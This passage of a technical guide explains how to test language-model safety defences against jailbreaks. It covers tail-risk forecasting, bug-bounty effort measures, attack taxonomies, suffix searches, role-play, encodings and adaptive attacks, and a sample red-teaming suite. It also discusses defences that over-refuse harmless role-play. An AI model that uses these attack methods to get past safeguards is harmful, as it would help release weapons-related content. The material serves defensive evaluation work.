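Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a nearly straight line as the logarithm of the number of queries increases. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In practice, this means that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Here is an invented example where the factor is two-thirds:

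| Number of queries | −ln p of the worst query | Chance that it gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

Someone who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But the forecast is that a million queries would probably include one that gets a harmful answer about one time in 15.

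Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers then calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would respond with a particular harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

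The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous direction. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries rather than just the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

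The probability of one exact sentence is only a rough measure of harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies a related method to 309 requests with 25 paraphrases each. It uses 30% of these 7,725 queries to predict how risky the worst of the other 70% would be. The predictions were close, but the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first. Predicting the worst of a billion varied queries would be much harder.

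Both studies drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues say that real attackers may adapt, which their forecasts don't cover. A forecast from role-play prompts can therefore help estimate the effect of more role-play prompts of the same sort, but not the effect of a suffix search.

A search like GCG has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. As Jones and colleagues point out, it can find failures that would never occur in ordinary use, and it can miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. A developer worried about both accidents and deliberate attacks needs both methods.

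### Hours, participants and the first break

A claim about effort suits deliberate attackers better, because testers can choose their attacks and learn from them. Developers often ask these testers to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a range of harmful requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a large test of this kind, a bug bounty that paid people to find weaknesses. Anthropic received 800 applications, invited 405 of the applicants, and estimates that 183 actively took part. They tried to find a universal jailbreak for ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None succeeded in an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about 26 hours per active participant. The total comes from a survey rather than a record of hours, so the 90% confidence interval is wide, from 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

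The rule of three also works for hours, if every hour has the same chance of producing a break. If testers found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, the average time to find one would be at least about 1,600 hours, with 95% confidence. At the low end of Anthropic's estimate, this minimum would be about 1,100 hours. But an expert is much more likely than a beginner to find a break in an hour, so these figures apply only to a similar mix of people.

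The follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), used eight questions and counted a response as a success only if it earned at least half the score of a response from a model without safeguards. To estimate the number of attacks, Anthropic counted queries only from people whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. This leaves out participants who used their access for something else, but it would also leave out any attacker good enough to get past the classifiers at least 95% of the time.

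UK AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts broke the older system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new attack. UK AISI has still found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

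The time needed to break a model also varies with the type of request and access. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a UK AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A claim that a model "takes seven hours to break" needs to include which requests the testers tried, since the same model may fail in minutes on others.

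The tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards in June 2026 show how differently people can measure effort. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Some of the tests used Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards instead of Fable 5 itself:

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty (Opus 4.8) | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on single tasks |
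| Private bounty (Fable 5) | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| UK AISI (Fable 5) | A few hours, then about two more days | Harmful answers to single messages, then some multi-step attacks |
| Trajectory Labs (Opus 4.8) | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | A working exploit for a Firefox vulnerability |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker (Fable 5) | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks |

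The public bounty looks by far the largest, but its 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours average only 36 seconds each. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks through the model's API, or go back a step after the classifier blocked them. The bounty is good evidence that quick attempts by many people rarely work, but much weaker evidence about what a patient expert with good software could do.

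UK AISI got its first harmful answers to single messages within hours, but the bounty required participants to complete whole tasks. UK AISI hadn't reliably completed a long task by the release. It also warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

The definition of a break matters as much as the number of hours spent testing. Anthropic counted thousands of hours of testing before the release without a universal jailbreak, yet the US government learned of a narrower one within three days of the release on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considers this minor, since weaker models could do the same, and it trained a new classifier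 that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The earlier claim about universal jailbreaks was still correct, but it did not cover narrower ones.

### Whose effort counts?

These measures are limited because effort depends on the attacker and the tools available at the time. UK AISI expects a beginner to need far longer than the seven hours its expert took. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A tool like this can replace many hours of expert work with computing time. But Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak after spending about five days trying to use the method against Fable 5's safeguards.

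The time to the first break also measures only the first attacker's effort. Later attackers need much less, because they can copy the attack. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks accounts for this by scoring how easily an attacker could obtain the technique separately from how much work it takes to use once they have it. A technique that took months to develop gets the lowest score for discoverability if its finder keeps it secret, and the highest if it is public.

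Effort is still a useful measure if the evaluator describes the attackers. Another team can check the claim that "Five experts with full programming access found no universal jailbreak in a week each, in June 2026", though the test would need repeating as attack tools improve. "The model withstood 1,000 hours of red-teaming" omits this description, so it could refer to a serious attack or to a thousand people trying for an hour each.

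### The cost of a broad test

A broad test quickly becomes expensive. Ten attack families with 12 settings each, five tries per setting and 200 seed requests would take

10 × 12 × 5 × 200 = 120,000 responses

At 1,000 tokens per response, the model has to write 120 million tokens and the judge has to read them. A person reading one response a minute would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

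This doesn't include the searches for suffixes. A single GCG suffix at the original settings takes 256,000 evaluations, more than twice the number of responses in the whole test. Each evaluation takes less compute than a full response, since the model only has to score a short opening. If the 12 suffix settings each need a separate suffix for each of the 200 requests, that makes 2,400 searches and about 614 million evaluations. Using one suffix per setting, optimised on 25 requests at once, reduces this to at most 77 million.

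### Where to spend the next part of the budget

Few teams can run every combination in full, and most of the responses would add little. A pilot that tries each of the 120 configurations once on each of 20 requests takes only 2,400 responses, or 2% of the total. A configuration that works on 30% of requests has a less than 0.1% chance (0.7^20) of failing on all 20, while one that works on 10% of requests has about a 12% chance. The pilot will therefore find nearly all the strong configurations but miss some of the weak ones.

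The evaluator can then spend most of the remaining budget on the attacks that did best, but shouldn't drop a family just because it failed in the pilot. A template that fails alone can still succeed with a suffix, as one did on Llama 2, so the evaluator should make at least one serious attempt to adapt each family to the defence.

Adding seed requests mainly makes the existing results more precise. If an attack works on half of 200 requests, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, and doubling the number of requests reduces it to about 5. That precision is useful for comparing two defences with similar scores, but it matters less than adding a missing attack family that might succeed 90% of the time.

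For the strongest current models, longer adaptive attacks look like a better use of money than more fixed prompts. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack with 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of the attacks. Attacks that disguised the request in a fixed way almost never worked, and most of the attacks that succeeded kept revising the prompt.

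Adaptive attacks need a model to write the prompts, and a cheaper one may be the better choice. Jones and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that each Sonnet query cost 10 to 100 times as much. In one case, Sonnet wrote better queries, but ten times as many Haiku queries, for the same money, produced a worse failure. Forecasts from small samples picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. A small trial of each attacking model is worth running, though it won't always identify the better one.

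To support a claim about how much effort an attack takes, an evaluator probably gains more from skilled people than from extra responses. The roughly 100,000 attempts in Anthropic's public bounty produced two successes, both on simpler tasks. Trajectory Labs adapted its earlier attack to the same kind of safeguards in five days and produced a working exploit for Firefox.

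## What should a red-teaming suite for a defence contain?

A red-teaming suite needs plain requests, several different kinds of attack, at least one attack adapted to each layer of the defence, and harmless requests that look like attacks. Published maps of known attacks can help an evaluator notice a missing kind, though they can't show which kind will work against a particular defence.

### Three maps of known attacks

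MLCommons (2026) recommends choosing attacks by their documented mechanisms rather than collecting them ad hoc. For this it uses a taxonomy by Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), who describe it in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. The taxonomy divides single-message jailbreaks into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms:

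| Family | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the spelling or wording but keeps the meaning |
| Encoding abuse | Puts the request into another representation or a structured format |
| Overt carriers | Tells the model to ignore its rules, or puts the request inside a role-play |
| Composition and ordering | Hides the request in a harmless context, or splits it into pieces |

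Each prompt gets exactly one label, so nobody can count it towards more than one category. But a prompt that combines a persona with a cipher gets only the label for whichever part seems dominant, so the taxonomy can't show which combinations a suite covers.

Version 1.0 of the benchmark has twelve attacks, including at least one from each category, so it covers at most twelve of the seventeen mechanisms. Its results also show why covering each family isn't enough. Encoding abuse includes structured formats, which were among the most successful attacks, and encoding tricks, which were among the least successful.

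Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, sort attacks along two axes. One is how the attacker searches for a prompt:

- writing a single prompt
- sampling many prompts and keeping the best
- choosing prompts from stored experience, without querying the target
- revising the prompt after each response from the target, as PAIR does

The other axis is how the prompt packages the request: by rewording it, putting it in a story or role, using a formal structure such as code, disguising it so that the model has to reconstruct it, or mixing several of these. The two axes give 20 combinations, of which the 30 attacks in the study cover only 12. For example, all three attacks that use a formal structure rely on a single prompt. Evaluators designing new tests can use this map to find promising combinations that nobody has tried.

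Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) built a broader map of attacks in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* to check what public benchmarks cover. The map has four targets (what the attacker wants) and six techniques, each defined by the safeguard it gets around. Using a language model, they extracted attacks from 932 papers, merged them into 2,521 groups, and sorted these into 507 types. The researchers derived 106 of these types from their own reasoning about possible threats rather than from the papers.

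The table shows the number of types in each cell. H marks the cells covered by HarmBench, which has 18 attack methods and 510 harmful behaviours. I marks those covered by InjecAgent (1,054 cases), and A marks those covered by AgentDojo (629 cases). Both test prompt injection against AI agents.

| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images or audio | Indirect injection | Model internals |
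|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacking tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Stealing information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Disrupting the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

### How much do the benchmarks cover?

Together, the three benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 4 if partly covered cells are excluded. HarmBench shares no cells with the two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, but those two cover the same two cells. Iyer and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that the three benchmarks share no cells.

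The figure of 6 out of 24 counts every cell alike, whether it holds 125 types of attack or none. Weighting the cells by their number of types gives a very different result:

(78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45) / 507 = 81%

Iyer and colleagues prefer the cell count because the number of types reflects what researchers have studied, which may not be what matters most in practice. Their point is fair for service disruption, which none of the benchmarks test. But five of the 24 cells contain no known attacks, including one of the six that the benchmarks supposedly cover. All four researchers work for Palo Alto Networks, a security company with a commercial interest in showing that existing tests have gaps. They published their data, so others can recount the cells with different weights.

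Only the top row matters for testing a defence against jailbreaks. HarmBench includes attacks from the cells that hold 364 of that row's 377 types, but with 18 methods it can't have tested most of those types.

A suite can also cover a cell and still miss an attack that belongs in it. Iyer and colleagues class GCG as obfuscation, alongside ciphers, because they consider its suffixes a way past input filters. But GCG leaves the request readable and mainly weakens the model's refusal. An evaluator who tested only Base64 could mark the obfuscation cell as covered without testing any suffixes.

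One attack can also have many names. GCG appears under 29 in 376 papers, so a suite assembled from paper titles could include the same attack several times and look broader than it is.

### Testing combinations

In *The Devil is in the Context*, a study of prompt injection, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) looked for missing combinations of attack properties. They describe each attack by nine binary properties, such as whether the user can see the injected instruction and whether it takes effect only under some condition. The nine properties form 36 pairs, each with four combinations of values, so there are 144 combinations to test.

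Chang and colleagues pooled nine benchmarks and found that 19 of the 144 combinations (13.2%) were still untested, as were 15 of the 36 combinations of two rarer values (41.7%). One of the benchmarks, LLMail-Inject, contains 208,095 attacks but only four scenarios.

A few attacks can cover all the pairs, because each attack involves a choice on all nine properties and so covers 36 combinations at once. If every combination is possible, six well-chosen attacks can cover all 144. Six are too few to measure how often each combination works, but they would quickly show whether any is worth studying.

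Chang and colleagues also rewrote 40 attacks from AgentDojo to have a less common set of properties. None of the originals worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, while seven of the rewritten versions (17.5%) did. The team chose this model partly because it resisted all the originals, which makes the contrast somewhat larger than it would be on a typical model.

The same approach suits role-play, where Chowdhury and colleagues found that a scenario and closing instructions work much better together than separately. An evaluator could vary five properties: the persona, the scenario, the closing instructions, the language and the presence of a suffix. Every pair of values from different properties would then appear together somewhere in the suite.

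### Thirty attacks on ten models

Fang and colleagues had AI agents turn published papers into working attacks, which took an average of 28 minutes each. They then ran 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. These are the results for three of the models:

| Model | Average success rate | Attacks that never worked | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 15 of 30 | 82% |
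| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 6 of 30 | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 0 of 30 | 100% |

On average, GPT-OSS-120B was the most robust of the ten models. Only two attacks worked on more than half of the requests: Mousetrap, which has the model reconstruct a disguised goal, succeeded on 82%, and RTS, which puts the request inside a crime report, on 51.1%. An evaluator who picked five of the 30 attacks at random would miss both of these with probability

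C(28, 5) / C(30, 5) = 69%

With 15 attacks picked at random, the chance of missing both would still be 24%.

Choosing attacks by the average success rate of their type doesn't solve this. On GPT-5.1, attacks that sample many prompts averaged 50.9%, while those that revise the prompt after each response averaged 26.8%. But the first average comes from only five attacks, and two of them are versions of the same attack, with success rates of 94% and 90%. The other three average 23.5%, below the 26.8% for attacks that revise the prompt. On GPT-4, revising the prompt did better than sampling, 71.5% to 45.0%.

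How an attack is implemented can also change its success rate. Fang and colleagues rebuilt each of five attacks twice, once from its paper alone and once with the original code as a guide. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, and for one attack the difference was 48.6 percentage points. A badly rebuilt attack makes a defence look stronger than it is, so an evaluator should first check that each attack works on an undefended model where it has worked before.

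The study ran each attack with one default configuration and included no attacks that need the model's gradients. Its results can help an evaluator choose readable attacks, but they don't replace a new search for adversarial suffixes.

### What pruning can lose

Running every known attack against every version of a defence takes a lot of compute, so evaluators usually use only a few representative attacks. In the CASCADE study, Luo and Han sorted 19 attacks into five groups of similar methods and gave every attack in a group the same number of tries per request. They then kept the attacks that did best across six undefended models, which left five for testing defences.

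This procedure is fair within each group, and it cut the number of attacks by almost three-quarters. But it dropped the whole persona group because it did poorly on newer models, and Luo and Han then ran their main defence tests on two older ones, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. On Vicuna, the three persona prompts had worked on 95–100% of requests, compared with 58% for plain requests. The study therefore can't show which defences would have stopped persona prompts on a model very vulnerable to them.

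Choosing attacks by their results on undefended models can also remove the one that works best against the defence. The template with a searched suffix had the highest average in the suffix group, and bare suffixes from DSN came second. Luo and Han kept both. If they had kept only the template, Prompt Guard would have appeared to stop suffix attacks completely on GPT-3.5, although the bare suffixes still worked on most requests.

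Pruning is safest for attacks that are near-copies of one another. The pilot should run with the defence switched on. Running all the discarded attacks once against the finished defence is also worthwhile, since 14 attacks on 100 requests take only 1,400 responses.

### The suite

The table lists what a full suite should contain. White-box access means access to the model's weights.

| Test | Reason to include it | White-box access |
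|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | They show how often the system gives harmful answers without any attack | No |
| Role-play prompts | Anyone can write them, and they contain no odd text for a filter to find | No |
| Freshly optimised suffixes | They test the refusals of this particular model, whereas old suffixes may simply fail to transfer | Yes, though a weaker search needs only output probabilities |
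| Encodings and translation | A model may understand text that its safety training or filter doesn't cover | No |
| Persuasion | It tests ordinary arguments without a persona or scenario | No |
| Conversations of several messages | The harmful goal may not be visible in any single message | No |
| Repeated sampling | It finds failures that happen only once in many tries | No |
| Combined attacks | Two attacks that fail separately may succeed together | Only when they include a fresh suffix |
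| An adaptive attack on each layer | A filter and a trained refusal have different weaknesses | For gradient attacks on a model or classifier |
| Skilled people | They find approaches that nobody has automated | No |
| Benign look-alikes | They show whether the defence detects harm or only the style of an attack | No |

A red-teaming suite should include plain requests, with no attack added, and give them as many tries as the attacks. In Luo and Han's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, suffixes from one variant of GCG worked on 8% of requests, while the same number of tries with plain requests worked on 22%.

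The choice of seed requests matters too. For the benchmark, Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 candidate requests on 12 systems and kept those that at least two systems answered unsafely. They then favoured requests that most of the other systems handled safely, so that an attack could still increase the number of unsafe answers. This excludes any request that nearly every system refuses, and some of the most dangerous requests may be among them. A developer worried about weapons should add those requests back.

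Before testing attacks that use encodings or translation, the evaluator should check that the model can read the encoded or translated text, for example by sending it a Base64 request for an onion soup recipe.

Persuasion also covers different methods. Giarrusso and colleagues condensed an earlier list of 40 persuasion techniques into six kinds, including appeals to authority, false urgency and threats. One prompt of each kind is a better start than six appeals to authority.

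An open-weight model needs more than prompt-based tests, because an attacker who has the weights can change the model itself, for example by erasing the refusal direction.

### Harmless requests that look like attacks

XSTest and OR-Bench are public sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They can show whether a defence refuses too much in ordinary use, but a suite also needs harmless requests inside the same role-play prompts, encodings and suffixes that it uses for attacks. Here is an invented result for one defence:

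| | Plain | Inside a role-play prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 96% | 92% |
| Harmless requests refused | 3% | 88% |

The bottom row shows that the defence refuses nearly all role-play and can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even though it looks excellent in the top row.

This comparison might have explained why three MLCommons systems were safer under attack than with plain requests. Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores alongside general ability scores. But general ability tests rarely contain anything like a role-play prompt, so they could easily miss a blanket refusal of role-play.

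In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, two defences had the same attack success rate, each letting through 3 of 40 rewritten attacks. But the agent completed 40% of its users' tasks with one, a small classifier, and 90% with the other, which removes injected instructions and passes on the remaining text.

How much over-refusal is acceptable depends on the product. A writing assistant that refuses most role-play is close to useless, while a bank's help desk that did the same would lose very little. Few people add random tokens to a harmless request, so blocking suffixes usually leads to fewer harmless requests being refused than blocking role-play does, except for users who paste in code or serial numbers.

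### An example: a filter in front of a model

Suppose a team has trained a filter that screens each message before it reaches an open-weight model and blocks those it classifies as harmful. To succeed, an attack has to get past the filter and then get a harmful answer from the model. The team should record the result of each step, because a low success rate may come entirely from the model's refusals.

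The team can save work by collecting the model's responses to fixed prompts once, without the filter, because the filter doesn't change the messages it lets through. With the filter on, an attack succeeds if the filter passes the prompt and the response is harmful. Adaptive attacks need separate runs, since their prompts depend on what the filter blocks.

The table gives a minimum suite for a small research group and a fuller one for a developer:

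| Test | Small research group | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Seed requests | 50 harmful and 50 matched harmless ones | 500 of each, in every area of harm |
| Plain requests | 20 tries each | 20 tries each, and 1,000 tries on a sample |
| Role-play | 4 prompts, 5 tries each | 50 prompts with the persona, scenario and closing instructions varied separately |
| Suffixes | 20 suffixes, each optimised on a request outside the test | Hundreds of suffixes, from searches with and without the filter |
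| Encodings and translation | 2 encodings and 2 languages, 5 tries each | Every language that the product supports, and any encoding that the model can read |
| Persuasion | 4 kinds, 5 tries each | All 6 kinds, with several prompts for each |
| Combined attacks | The best role-play prompt with each of the 20 suffixes | Every pair of families |
| Conversations | 1 automated attack, 5 conversations of up to 10 messages | Several automated attacks, and conversations written by people |
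| Adaptive attacks | 1 attack on the filter, up to 100 queries per request | Separate attacks on the filter, on the model and on both together |
| Skilled people | 2 people from outside the team for a day | Paid experts for several weeks |
| Benign look-alikes | The harmless requests in all the fixed prompts | The same, and a sample of real messages |

For the small group, the six tests with fixed prompts each use 20 tries per request, so their results are comparable. They take 6 × 20 × 50 = 6,000 responses. The conversations add at most 2,500 and the adaptive attack at most 5,000, for a total of at most 13,500. The 20 suffix searches need about 5.1 million evaluations at GCG's original settings, which is feasible on a small model. If the group doesn't have enough compute for that, it should run a smaller search and report its size rather than reuse old suffixes and call the result a GCG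 test.

Here are some invented results for the small suite. The first two columns show how many of the 50 requests got a harmful answer on at least one try. The last column shows the share of harmless prompts of the same type that the filter blocked.

| Test | Filter off | Filter on | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 4 | 0 | 2% |
| Role-play | 38 | 30 | 12% |
| Suffixes | 15 | 0 | 96% |
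| Adaptive attack on the filter | 41 | 36 | not tested |

The filter stops every suffix attack, but it also blocks nearly every harmless request with a suffix, so it is probably detecting the suffix's odd text. It does little against role-play, and an attacker who rewrites prompts in response to the filter succeeds on 36 of 50 requests. The team now knows to improve the filter's handling of readable prompts before doing more work on suffixes.

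Even if every attack had failed on all 50 requests, the success rate of the same attacks on similar requests could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three. The group could reasonably say its filter had passed a first test, but a developer should want the larger suite before relying on the filter to protect weapons information.

### What to report

A reader can interpret the results only if the report includes:

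- **Results by family:** the success rate per request for each family, with plain requests as the baseline, and the union coverage of the whole suite.
- **Settings:** every configuration that the evaluator tried, including the ones that never worked.
- **Tries:** the number per request, and whether they were independent or each depended on the previous response.
- **Budget:** the queries and computing used in each search, the attacker's access to the system, and the hours and experience of any human testers.
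- **Judge error:** missed jailbreaks and false alarms in each family, from responses that people have checked.
- **Held-out attacks:** results on attacks that the defence's developers didn't see while building it.
- **Harmless requests:** the share that the defence blocked, both plain and inside attack prompts.

The held-out attacks should include whole families. For example, keeping all persuasion attacks out of training gives better evidence of how the defence handles unfamiliar attacks than holding back ten prompts from a collection of 50 role-play prompts. The developers also shouldn't keep adjusting the defence until it passes the held-out tests, because the attacks are then no longer held out.

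The report should also name the models used to write the attacks, because attacks developed with a model may work unusually well on it. For one MLCommons attack, Maple and colleagues used Qwen2.5 7B to generate prompts, then found that it was also one of the eight systems under test. They kept the model in the benchmark, disclosed the overlap, and calculated that removing the attack wouldn't change the model's grade.

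### Should evaluators publish their attacks?

Publishing attack prompts lets other teams repeat a test and find mistakes in it. JailbreakBench, an open benchmark, requires researchers to release their prompts when they submit results. But developers can train their models on published prompts, or tune them to a published judge, and raise their scores without making the models more robust.

MLCommons therefore keeps the attacks, prompts and code secret. It publishes the scoring rules, the judge's error rates and the combined results for each category, and lets authorised auditors see the rest. One member organisation has reviewed the attack code. MLCommons also left closed models out of its tests, partly because it couldn't control whether their providers would store the prompts.

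Preventing misuse is a weaker reason for secrecy when the attack is already public. Fang and colleagues rebuilt eight of their 30 attacks without official code, so hiding a benchmark's version of a published method won't stop a capable attacker for long. They released their code but acknowledged that it makes known attacks easier to run. A new prompt that works on a current model is more dangerous, since anyone can copy it without understanding the method.

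A reasonable compromise is to publish the methods, settings, results and an older set of prompts, and to keep a newer set private for held-out tests and auditors. The evaluator can replace the private set regularly and release the old one once its prompts no longer work on current systems. Comparing results on the two sets also helps detect overfitting. If both sets are equally hard for models released before either existed, but a new defence does much better on the public set, its developers have probably fitted it to the public prompts.
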